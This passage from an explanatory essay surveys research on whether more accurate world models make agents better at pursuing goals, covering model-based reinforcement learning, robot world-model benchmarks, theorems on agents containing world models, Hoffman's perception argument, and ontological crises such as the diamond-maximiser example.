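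Lambert and colleagues also deliberately altered a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. An automatic search adjusted the last layer of the network, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible, with a heavy penalty if the likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Plans made with the two models were similar except around one moment, when a small change in the predictions caused the controller to make a mistake.

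This shows that a model can become slightly more accurate and much less useful, even when accuracy is measured on situations the agent encounters. It is weak evidence about typical training, because the experiment deliberately searched for models that earn low reward. A search for high reward at the same likelihood might have found models more useful than the original. The experiment also started from a single model, and the figure of 98 is an average over five trials.

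Planners run a milder search of this kind by themselves. Suppose a model predicts the exact travel times of 99 routes but wrongly predicts that the hundredth, which is slow, is the quickest at five minutes. A planner looking for the quickest route will choose it every time, much as an agent can exploit a flawed reward. A model that overestimated all 100 times by 25% would have a larger average error, but the planner would still find the best route.

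### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a simulation very similar to the driver's problem. An agent on an 8-by-8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the situation. Six matter for the task, such as the key's position, and six don't, such as the position of a wandering object. They took a perfect model and added noise to some of its predictions, so they could shift error from one group to the other while keeping the total the same.

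With noise only on the irrelevant numbers, the total error was 0.151 and the agent reached the goal in 97 per cent of attempts, as often as with the perfect model. With most of the noise on the relevant numbers, the total error was 0.152 and the agent succeeded in only 37 per cent.

Across 55 models, lower total error went with slightly more success. The rank correlation was −0.25, where −1 would mean that every increase in error went with less success. For error on the six relevant numbers alone, it was −0.84. We can learn little about trained models from the size of the −0.25, however, because 48 of the 55 models had artificial noise, and the researchers decided where to put it. Among the seven models that learned from data, neither measure of error reliably predicted which were more successful.

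Another trained model made the same mistake as the one that left out the rare flood. It learned from 12,000 random moves, few of which picked up the key. After a pickup, the model predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", but the door opens only if this value is above 0.5. The planner therefore treated the goal as unreachable, and the agent never reached it. The model's total error was no higher than that of some noisy models with which the agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

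An error also does little harm if it is the same for every option. Suppose three routes take 30, 35 and 40 minutes. One model predicts 50, 55 and 60. Its average squared error is 400, but it puts the routes in the right order. Another model predicts 36, 35 and 34. Its average squared error is only 24, but it ranks the slowest route as the fastest.

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in trained world models. They split each model's error into a part shared by all the actions under consideration and a part that differs between actions. In the example, all of the pessimistic model's error is shared, while the other model's error consists only of differences between actions. They tested four families of models on four simulated tasks (16 combinations), with 300 possible action sequences from each starting point.

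The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. The researchers then used the real outcomes to correct one part of the error at a time. In six combinations, correcting only the error in the differences between actions led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. No combination clearly showed the reverse. In a separate study with a fifth model, however, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks, so which error matters more varies from case to case.

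Models tend to learn little about how the effects of actions differ, because each recording they train on shows the result of only one action. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) describes how a model can achieve a low error through "visual inertia". The next image usually looks much like the last one whatever the agent does, so a model can predict it well with little use of the action. Such a model is little help in planning, which requires predicting what would happen if the agent acted differently.

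In some cases prediction error falls because the model has learned less. Many of these models are latent world models, which turn each image into a short internal summary and predict the next summary rather than the next image. Min and colleagues report that when they removed the part of training that keeps the summaries varied, prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000 and success fell on every task. The model had learned to give nearly the same summary to every image, which made the next summary very easy to predict. This is a good reason to distrust prediction error as a measure of such a model, but it doesn't show that better beliefs do harm, because the model could no longer tell situations apart.

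### When the planner is the problem

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three trained versions of one latent world model on a task where an agent had to move through two rooms joined by a door. The least accurate version had about seven times the one-step prediction error of the most accurate. For goals 25 steps away, more accurate versions succeeded more often. For goals 100 steps away, with 150 steps allowed, the least accurate version reached 80 per cent, while the other two reached 14 and 26 per cent. The two more accurate versions ended up farther from the goal, on average, than an agent that moved at random.

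Three versions on one task, each trained once, can't establish a general pattern. And the cause may be the planner's objective rather than the model's predictions. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), which examines the same puzzle, argues that the models already contained the information needed for the distant goals, but that the objective kept the planner from using it. If so, a better objective would help without any change to the model's beliefs.

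Other experiments also show how much success depends on the planner. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), an agent that imagined five steps ahead and never checked what had happened succeeded in 23 per cent of attempts. Imagining thirty steps ahead raised this to 36 per cent, and checking the actual outcome after every step as well raised it to 52 per cent. Without such checks, each new plan starts from a predicted situation and small errors can build up, so a model that predicts one step better can still predict a hundred steps worse.

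### Models that only have to get the value right

If only some facts matter to a choice, a model can leave out the others. The value equivalence principle makes this idea exact. The value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. A planner estimates it by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of whatever comes next. A model m is value equivalent to the real environment m* if this sum comes out the same for both:

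E_m[r + γ v(s′)] = E_m*[r + γ v(s′)]

Here, v is an estimate of value and γ is the discount on later rewards. The equation must hold in every situation, for every policy and every estimate v in some chosen set. *Should Models Be Accurate?* (Saleh, Martin and colleagues, 2022) notes that planning with a value-equivalent model leads to the same solution as planning with an accurate one.

A value-equivalent model can be false as well as incomplete. Suppose a lever always opens a red room worth 5 points, but the model predicts that it opens a green room, also worth 5 points. The model predicts the wrong room every time the agent pulls the lever, but it gives the right value for pulling it.

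The best-known system built on this idea is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games at a very high level. DeepMind trained its model to predict the reward, the value of the position and which moves look promising, but not to reproduce the board or the screen. MuZero shows that an agent can plan very well without a realistic model, but not that a more realistic model would have made it play worse. Its success still depended on accurate predictions of what its planner used.

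Saleh and colleagues tested whether an unrealistic model can be better than an accurate one. They used Dyna, a method in which a system learns from both real experience and practice experience that its model generates. In theory, the system can learn faster from unrealistic practice. If ten situations lead to the same results and have the same value, an unrealistic model can merge them into one imaginary situation and update all ten at once, while an accurate model would need ten separate practice steps.

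Their experiment took place in a hallway six squares long and three wide. At each step, a random wind blew the agent diagonally forward. Every 300 trips the rewards changed: either finishing in the top row earned 1 point, or finishing in the bottom row lost 1 point. The system had to predict the reward to expect from each square. The researchers compared four ways of learning:

- learning only from real experience
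- also replaying all past experience
- replaying only the movements that stayed the same after the rewards changed
- practising on invented experience from a model called SynthDyna

SynthDyna's model learned to generate whatever practice experience made the system's next predictions of real rewards more accurate, whether or not it resembled the real hallway. Replaying everything worked worst, because old experience contradicted the current rewards. Replaying only the stable movements worked better than learning from real experience alone. SynthDyna had the lowest average error over the last 600 trips, by a statistically significant margin.

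In the experiment, a useful but unrealistic model beat an accurate one. But the hallway has only 18 squares and the agent never chooses an action, so the result is about learning to predict and doesn't extend to control. The accurate model also represented only the movements that never changed. A model that captured when the rewards would switch would have been more accurate, but the study didn't include one. SynthDyna also improved a kind of accuracy, because its invented practice made the system's estimates of real rewards better.

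### Do better predictions lead to more success for robots?

Larger world models generate video of what a robot would see if it took a given action. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models help agents complete tasks. An agent proposed several plans, the world model generated a video of each, and the agent carried out the most promising one. The table gives success rates for an agent based on a vision-language model, which processes images and text.

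| Task | No world model | Best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying an object that is partly hidden or seen from an odd angle | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Finding the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

These gains are somewhat inflated, since they come from the best of many models. The robot arm succeeded four more times in 200 attempts. Still, world models clearly helped with the first two tasks, where the agent mainly had to predict how a scene would look from another position. They were less useful for predicting what happens when a gripper touches something.

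Zhang and colleagues found that attractive, sharp video didn't guarantee success, and that "controllability", or how well the motion in the video matches the action the agent intended, mattered more. They measured controllability by how closely the generated images resembled what the agent would really have seen, so it is a form of predictive accuracy, and it rose together with success. Further training on recordings of actions and their results also helped, raising one video model's success at identifying objects from 58.3 to 62.6 per cent.

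*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 measures of video quality into one score for each of 14 models. The score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with how useful the videos were for training robots, and only 0.360 with success at planning a robot's actions. All three correlations are positive, so better video didn't go with worse performance. The planning test covered only six models, so the true correlation for planning could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9.

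In the planning test, the best world model for each task adjusted a bottle in 20 per cent of attempts and rang a bell in 35 per cent. A policy that went directly from images to actions succeeded in 77 per cent of attempts with the bottle and 66 per cent with the bell. World models did better as a source of training data. A policy trained on videos from one of them rang the bell in 71 per cent of attempts, compared with 66 per cent for a policy trained on real recordings, although it did much worse than that policy with the bottle.

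*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) holds that a robot's predictions matter only as far as they help it act. Most tests don't measure whether predictions help. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 sets of tests for robots and world models. Only four, including *World-in-World* and *WorldArena*, turned predictions into actions and scored the result. Only 11 explicitly compared agents that use a world model with agents that act directly. The paper concludes that the field can't yet say whether world models make better robots, or at which tasks.

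The evidence so far suggests that how good a video looks only weakly predicts how useful it is, while accuracy about the effects of actions correlates with success. None of these comparisons found that more accurate models were generally worse for action.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to keep reducing the error until there is hardly any left. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theorem that limits how wrong a model can be about the total reward of a policy π:

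|J_model(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ (√2 γ R_max / (1 − γ)²) × (√ε_model + 2√ε_π)

J is the expected total reward, R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. ε_model is the model's error, and ε_π measures how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. If both shrink to zero, the model's estimates of reward become exact and the mismatch disappears.

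But the guarantee is weak when some error remains. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the policy is the one that collected the data. A model error of 0.01 then guarantees only that the estimated total reward is within about 12.7 of the true total, which can't exceed 10. To guarantee an estimate within 1, the error would have to be about 0.00006. Models with limited capacity may never reach that accuracy in a complicated environment, and Wei and colleagues mention studies in which further gains in accuracy improved performance less and less.

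Another remedy is to give more weight in training to the errors that matter. Lambert and colleagues weighted each cart-pole example by how close it was to the ideal course of action. This helped when there were few examples, but results became more variable when there were many. Performance fell when all the examples were too close to the ideal, because the model couldn't handle small deviations. The method also requires knowing the ideal course in advance, which is usually what the agent is trying to find.

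Wang and colleagues tried several weightings in the key-and-door task, with these average results over five training runs:

| What training emphasised | Total error | Success |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve numbers equally | 0.145 | 75% |
| Picking up the key and opening the door | 0.128 | 79% |
| The six relevant numbers | 0.111 | 35% |
| Only the six relevant numbers | 0.102 | 4% |

The model with the lowest total error did worst. It also had the lowest error on the relevant numbers, so even measuring error only on relevant facts can be misleading. Because training had ignored the other six numbers, the model's simulated futures drifted into situations unlike any in its training data, where it predicted poorly. Emphasising the two critical events may have helped, but the gain of four percentage points is within the normal variation between training runs.

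A more thorough approach is to train the model and the policy for the same objective. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, derive a score that both can maximise. It adds up the reward the policy would earn in the model, on a logarithmic scale, and subtracts a penalty for relying on events that are more likely in the model than in reality. The score is never higher than the logarithm of the policy's real expected reward, so a policy with a high score must also earn a high real reward on average.

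Surprisingly, the model that maximises this score is optimistic. If a course of events τ has a real probability of p(τ) and a total reward of R(τ), the best model gives it this probability:

q(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / Σ_τ′ p(τ′)R(τ′)

For example, if an action is equally likely to earn 3 points or 1, the model predicts 3 points with a probability of 3/4. This optimism can encourage the agent to explore, and the penalty keeps the policy from relying on it as if it were accurate. A practical method loosely based on this score matched earlier methods and did better on some tasks where rewards are hard to find. As with SynthDyna, the designers deliberately gave up some accuracy, and the agent could still act well because another part of the system corrected for the error.

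All of these methods except reducing error everywhere fit the model to a particular goal, so it works less well if the goal changes. Wang and colleagues changed the task on their grid so that a colour that had meant nothing in the original task showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a trap. They compared a model that was unreliable about the colour with one that was unreliable about a detail that mattered in neither task. Both had succeeded 97 per cent of the time in the original task. In the new one, the model that was unreliable about the colour dropped to 82 per cent, although its total error was slightly lower than the other's.

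Lambert and colleagues found a similar problem when they used cart-pole models to move the cart to positions other than the centre. The models worked for nearby positions but did worse for distant ones, which were rare in the training data. Wang and colleagues also cite an analysis that found MuZero's learned model accurate on the kind of play it was trained on but unreliable for unfamiliar policies.

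Many false models satisfy the equation for value equivalence if it has to hold for only a few estimates of value. Each new goal adds estimates that the model has to get right, which rules out some of these models. If the estimate v can be anything, it can be 1 for the red room and 0 everywhere else, and then a model that predicts the green room fails. A model that has to serve every possible goal must give every outcome the right probability, so only the true model is left. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues that agents able to pursue many goals must have learned a predictive model of their environment.

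Even an agent with a fixed goal has to accept some of this loss, because different facts can matter to the same goal at different times. The driver always wants to get home. Today that depends on which road is flooded, but next week, if the tank is empty, it will depend on whether the only petrol shop is open.

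## How much accurate knowledge pursuing a goal requires

A courier who accepts orders for any address needs to know far more roads than a commuter who only drives home. Richens and colleagues make this idea exact by proving that agents able to pursue many goals must have learned a predictive model. Their proof shows how an observer can recover that model from the agent's choices alone. The theorem is the best argument that knowledge and goal pursuit go together, because it holds however engineers built or trained the agent.

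### What the theorem assumes

The agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. The probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and never changes. Together, these transition probabilities are a complete model of the environment. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, can eventually get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random.

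A simple goal is to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a goal can also offer several sequences, any one of which is enough. The goal depth is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either fix a broken machine through a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the repairs often go wrong, it should look for an engineer, and if engineers are hard to find, it should try the repairs. To choose well, it needs some idea of how likely each option is to work.

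The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to a given depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could achieve. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 72 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore have a low failure rate even if it often fails at goals that are hard for any agent.

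### Reading knowledge from choices

If a drinks machine delivers a drink on 70 per cent of presses, an observer who doesn't know this figure can give an agent a goal that can be met in two ways. The agent can raise its left hand and then get at most k drinks from the next ten presses, or raise its right hand and then get more than k. The hand it raises shows which alternative it is pursuing.

If k is 6, the chance of getting more than six drinks is 65 per cent, so the best agent raises its right hand. If k is 7, the chance of getting at most seven drinks is 62 per cent, so it raises its left hand. The observer increases k from zero, sees the agent switch hands when k reaches 7, and infers that the machine works about seven times in ten.

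An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because raising the wrong hand when k is 6 would give it a 35 per cent chance of success, little more than half the best available. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the observer learns less. More presses make the estimate more precise.

Theorem 1 limits the observer's error. If P is a true transition probability, P̂ is the observer's estimate and n is the goal depth, then:

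|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11 (5 attempts) and 0.07 at depth 101 (50 attempts). Each attempt adds two to the depth, one for getting into position and one for the result, and the opening move adds one more.

The theorem also covers poor agents. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but if it maintains that rate on goals up to depth 901, the error is again at most 0.07. At any failure rate below 1, competence at longer goals guarantees a more accurate model, so an agent can't keep getting better at long and varied goals while its knowledge of the environment stays poor.

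An agent with an accurate model can still plan badly and fail. The theorem shows that a successful agent's choices contain enough information for someone else to build a model, but not that the agent consults one when it acts.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned a model from a record of random moves and planned with that model. The method used the agents' choices about goals of depth 50 to recover the transition probabilities, with an average error of 0.157 for agents that learned from 500 moves and 0.034 for those that learned from 10,000. The agents with longer records could also handle longer goals at the same average failure rate, which is unsurprising because they were built to plan with their models. The more informative result is that the method worked even though every agent failed completely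 at some goals, which meant that the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents.

### Where accuracy isn't required

An agent that cares only about the next step may need to know very little. Suppose it has one chance to turn on a light, and two buttons are equally likely to do it. It can do no better than press the left button, whether each button works 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent, so its choice reveals nothing about the probability. Theorem 2 uses environments like this to show that an observer can't even narrow down the transition probabilities from the choices of a perfect agent of this kind. If one button works more often than the other, the agent does need to know which, but not how often either one works.

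Even agents with long goals can ignore rare events. If the drinks machine delivers two drinks on one press in a thousand, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 could be wrong about that probability by almost 0.005, nearly five times its true value, and may never have learned that this can happen. In the theorem, a goal is either achieved or missed, and all failures are equally bad. An agent would have more reason to know about a rare event, such as a fire, if it could lose everything as a result.

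The theorem's most important limit for a fixed goal is that it requires competence at many goals. As stated, it requires competence at every goal up to the chosen depth. The proof needs far fewer, about n either-or goals for each probability, but these are in effect bets on the probability the observer wants to know. An agent that only wants a drink and has no deadline can keep pressing the button, which works whether the machine delivers 70 per cent of the time or 7 per cent.

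### Randomised, blind and uneven agents

Two papers from 2026 change the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that sometimes choose at random. Their failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that knows nothing can always get at least half the best possible chance of success by flipping a coin between two alternatives. The guarantee is also weaker. With 50 attempts, a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error rises from about 0.07 to 0.12.

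Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Each goal needs only two alternative sequences, such as "the machine fails on the next press" and "the machine delivers three drinks in a row". With the 70 per cent machine, the best agent prefers three drinks in a row (34 per cent) to one failure (30 per cent), but prefers one failure to four drinks in a row (24 per cent). Both choices fit only if the machine's chance of delivering a drink on each press is between about 68 and 72 per cent.

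The theorem extends to partial observability, where the agent can't see everything about its situation. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to real states, which the agent can reach by wandering at random without ever knowing that it has succeeded. Its only informed choice is the first one, between the two alternatives. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent could pursue them perfectly without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. The result might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly, since wandering takes time.

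The other paper, *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), questions whether any real agent is competent at everything. It proves that if an imperfect agent chooses actions based on its current state and goal, no limit below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth, because small shortfalls multiply. An agent with 95 per cent of the best possible chance of success at one step has only about 8 per cent of the best possible chance at a goal that repeats the step 50 times.

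The paper therefore considers one transition at a time. If the agent has a failure rate below one half on goals that test a particular transition, its choices determine the transition's probability to within a small error. Where the agent performs badly, the paper proves that its behaviour is also consistent with a false model, so an observer can't tell what it knows. Success at goals therefore requires accurate knowledge only of the parts of the environment where the agent succeeds.

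Lu and colleagues studied an agent in a simulated maze with 625 states. The agent learned from a limited number of random moves, so its model of the maze was accurate in only some places. When they put a key and a door where their test had found the model reliable, the agent took a nearly ideal route to both. When they put a pen and paper in places that had failed the test, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The model's errors did no harm until a goal depended on the places where it was wrong. The test requires the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, so it can check an agent's knowledge only of places that the tester already understands.

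### The case for perceiving payoffs

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues argue that evolution favours perception tuned to payoffs over accurate perception. They compare the senses to a computer desktop. An icon looks nothing like the circuits and code behind it, and is useful because it hides them.

*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) tested the idea in a simulation where too little or too much of a resource is harmful, as with water. Two creatures take turns choosing among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of the resource. A territory with 50 units gives the highest payoff, and the payoff falls as the quantity moves away from 50 in either direction. One type of creature sees the exact quantity and knows the payoff for each quantity. Another sees only three colours,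 which stand for low, middle and high quantities. A third also sees three colours, but they stand for good, middling and bad payoffs, so 5 units and 95 units look the same to it.

The table gives each type's average payoff when it competes against a creature that sees payoffs. In the last column, the creature that sees exact quantities loses 10 per cent of its average payoff for the information it uses, and the others lose much less because they use less information.

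| What the creature sees | Information is free | Information has a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quantity | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| Low, middle or high quantity | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Good, middling or bad payoff | 61.8 | 61.4 |

When information is free, the most accurate creature earns the most, whichever type it competes against, and drives the others to extinction, as one would expect from Good's theorem. The creature that sees payoffs wins only when exact perception uses up more than about 4 per cent of the payoff it brings in. This threshold falls to 2.8 per cent with 30 territories, and to 0.5 per cent with 30 resources in each of three territories, because exact perception then takes in far more information.

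In some of their other simulations, accurate creatures also took longer to look, so a creature that saw only "enough" or "not enough" could choose first. Mark and colleagues conclude that natural selection can eliminate accurate perception but does not always do so. Their results are good evidence that accuracy may not be worth the resources it takes, but they don't show that accuracy itself is harmful.

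The later theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* compares two ways of using the same sensory signals, without relying on such costs. An agent using the "truth" strategy finds the most likely state of the world behind each signal and acts as if that state were certain. An agent using the "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could have caused the signal, weighted by their probabilities.

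The paper gives an example with three foods worth 20, 4 and 3 points. A creature has to choose between two items that give it different signals:

| | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5.0 |
| Signal 2 | 3/15 | 3/15 | 9/15 | 6.6 |

The truth strategy takes signal 1 to mean the food worth 4 and signal 2 to mean the food worth 3. It chooses signal 1 and gets an average of 5. The fitness-only strategy chooses signal 2 because that signal has a one in five chance of leading to the best food, and it gets an average of 6.6.

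The names "truth" and "fitness-only" are misleading. Both strategies start from the same accurate probabilities, but the truth strategy discards most of them by treating the most likely state as certain, while the fitness-only strategy uses them all to maximise expected utility. If accurate belief means giving each possibility the probability that the evidence supports, the fitness-only creature acts on the more accurate beliefs. The theorem shows that treating a guess as a certainty lowers expected utility, and doesn't show that more accurate beliefs make a creature less successful.

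The theorem also states that, across all possible payoffs and starting probabilities, the fitness-only strategy has at least an (m − 3)/(m − 1) chance of strictly dominating the truth strategy, where m is the number of different signals. This lower bound is one half for 5 signals and 98 per cent for 101. The proof counts the ways the two strategies could prefer different signals, as if their preferences were unrelated. But both strategies use the same probabilities and payoffs, and the most likely state often contributes most to the average, so in practice they may agree much more often.

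### When goals vary

Hoffman's own account of fitness suggests a reply, because it makes the payoff of a state of the world depend on the organism, its condition and the type of action it is considering (Hoffman and Singh, 2012). Water is worth much more to a thirsty animal than to one that has just drunk. A single animal therefore has many payoff functions in a day, and a way of seeing that suits one may be useless for the next.

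*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* answers that the theorem also covers changing payoffs, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. This is true of the fitness-only strategy as the paper defines it, but only because that strategy keeps track of the real states. Suppose the creature has eaten so much of the richest food that more of it is worth nothing. Signal 1 is now worth an average of 3.5 and signal 2 only 2.6, so the creature should switch to signal 1. It can work this out if it still has the probabilities, but if it remembers only that signal 2 was worth more, it will now choose wrongly every time.

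*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) bases its reply to Hoffman on the number of goals that perception serves. Earlier simulations gave creatures a single payoff function, but people use perception for many unrelated purposes. Someone who looks at a stick may want to know how well it would burn or how well it would serve as a weapon. The stick looks the same in both cases, because perception is largely automatic and goals have little influence on it. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, this kind of inflexible perception had to become more accurate as the number of independent goals increased.

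Suppose sticks are either dry or damp and either long or short, and that only dryness matters for a fire and only length matters for a fight. A creature that only makes fires can manage with two categories, "good" and "bad". A creature that also fights needs four, one for each kind of stick, so its categories match the real differences among sticks. Each further goal that depends on another yes-or-no property doubles the number of categories. Dalla Riva's theorem about creatures that use one way of perceiving for many tasks shows the same pattern.

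The reply is weaker if perception can change with the goal. A creature that saw only dryness when cold and only length when threatened would need just two categories at a time. But if it passed a stick while gathering firewood and was attacked an hour later, it would have no memory of the stick's length, so it wouldn't know whether the stick was long enough to be worth going back for.

### One goal or many

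An agent needs the least general accuracy when it pursues a single fixed goal. For some goals a value-equivalent model is enough, and for others, such as getting one drink with no deadline, the agent hardly needs a model at all. An agent that is competent at every goal up to a great depth needs an accurate model of nearly everything except rare events.

It isn't always obvious where a particular agent belongs on this scale. An assistant whose only goal is to carry out its user's instructions has one goal in the ordinary sense, but under the theorem it has as many goals as there are instructions. A thermostat has one goal in both senses. Even a single fixed goal, such as making a profit, can require an agent to negotiate, schedule deliveries and forecast the weather. The number of final goals is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent needs to know, unless the situations it will meet are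 also few and predictable.

An agent that needs little accuracy isn't necessarily harmed by having more. Mark and colleagues tested this in a version of their simulation where a larger quantity always gave a higher payoff. Their simulated creatures divided the range from 1 to 100 into evenly spaced categories, and the researchers varied the number of boundaries between them. When using information carried no penalty, more boundaries raised the average payoff until there were about ten. Further boundaries made the creatures' perception more accurate but didn't change the payoff. When each bit of information carried a penalty, the payoff peaked at a certain number of categories and fell beyond it. Extra information can similarly burden an AI system by using up computing time and capacity.

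## When new knowledge undoes the concepts a goal is stated in

A driver who learns that a flood has closed a road still knows what "home" means and still wants to get there. Some discoveries, though, change an agent's ontology, the set of basic things and properties it uses to describe the world. The agent's goal is defined in terms of some of those things. If a better theory leaves them out, the agent may predict more accurately but have no way to tell which outcomes meet its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

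De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal depends on how the atoms there move. In quantum physics, atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined objects, so an agent that adopted quantum physics might describe the region without mentioning atoms.

### The diamond maximiser

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. An agent's only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. This seems easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. The agent learns atomic physics from them, and its model represents each carbon atom as a basic object with the code 6. The programmers write a goal that counts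 the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s.

The agent then discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but nothing with the code 6, so the goal gives a count of zero whatever the agent does.

A person would conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons, and would count those atoms. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports no known general formula for it. Even the obvious answer leaves some cases open. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't settle whether it counts.

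An agent that fails to restate its goal in terms of the new theory may keep acting as if the old one were true. Suppose it still gives the old theory a 1 per cent chance of being true, and its goal ignores any diamond made of protons and neutrons. One plan would make 10 diamonds under either theory. Another would make 11 if the old theory is true and none if it is false. The agent counts only the diamonds it would make if the old theory is true, so it scores the first plan at 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 and the second at 0.01 × 11 = 0.11. It chooses the second and almost certainly makes no diamonds.

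Arbital describes an extreme version, in which an agent can only consider theories where the universe is made of indivisible atoms. When its experiments reveal nuclei, its best explanation is that a giant computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside this computer. But this failure is caused by the agent's false beliefs, because its designers gave it no way to believe the true theory.

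The same failure can happen without new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. Arbital predicts that such an agent would find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics, and a goal tied to the old representation would then fail.

### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. Each model has a finite number of states. For every action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's actions and sensors don't change, so both models cover the same actions and observations.

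The translation φ gives each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states r that it might correspond to:

U_new(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) U_old(r)

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation ψ in the opposite direction, and chooses the pair that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. The search minimises this total:

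Σ_x [D(T_newˣ ‖ ψ T_oldˣ φ) + D(T_oldˣ ‖ φ T_newˣ ψ)] + D(A_new ‖ A_old φ) + D(A_old ‖ A_new ψ)

D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The terms with T compare what actions lead to, and the terms with A compare what the agent would observe. The search does not use the goal.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program ran the search ten times from random starting points and found several different solutions. The best one gave these values for φ, rounded here:

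| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The imitation is only rough. To predict a step right from new square 1, the agent translates it to old square 1, steps right to old square 2 and translates back. This gives a probability of 72 per cent to new square 2, the correct answer, and 27 per cent to new square 3. But the goal carries over perfectly. The old squares had values of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the new squares have values of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still goes to the right end.

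A goal about the middle of the corridor translates less well. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on old square 3. The values of the new squares are 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, so it now prefers square 4. Old square 3 was both the third from the left and the second from the right. In the longer corridor these are different squares, and the second from the right gets the higher value. If the programmer meant the third from the left, the agent now prefers the wrong square, but nothing in the old model shows which one the programmer meant.

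Sometimes two translations fit equally well. Suppose both models contain two rooms that look the same, and the agent's only action is to walk from one to the other. The total mismatch is zero if φ matches each room with itself, and it is still zero if φ swaps them, because each room still looks the same and leads to the other. An agent that wanted to be in the first room will still want that under one translation, but will want to be in the second room under the other. De Blanc's method can't break the tie because, by design, it doesn't use the states' labels.

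De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and offers it mainly to get others working on the problem.

### From a failed translation to a general trade-off

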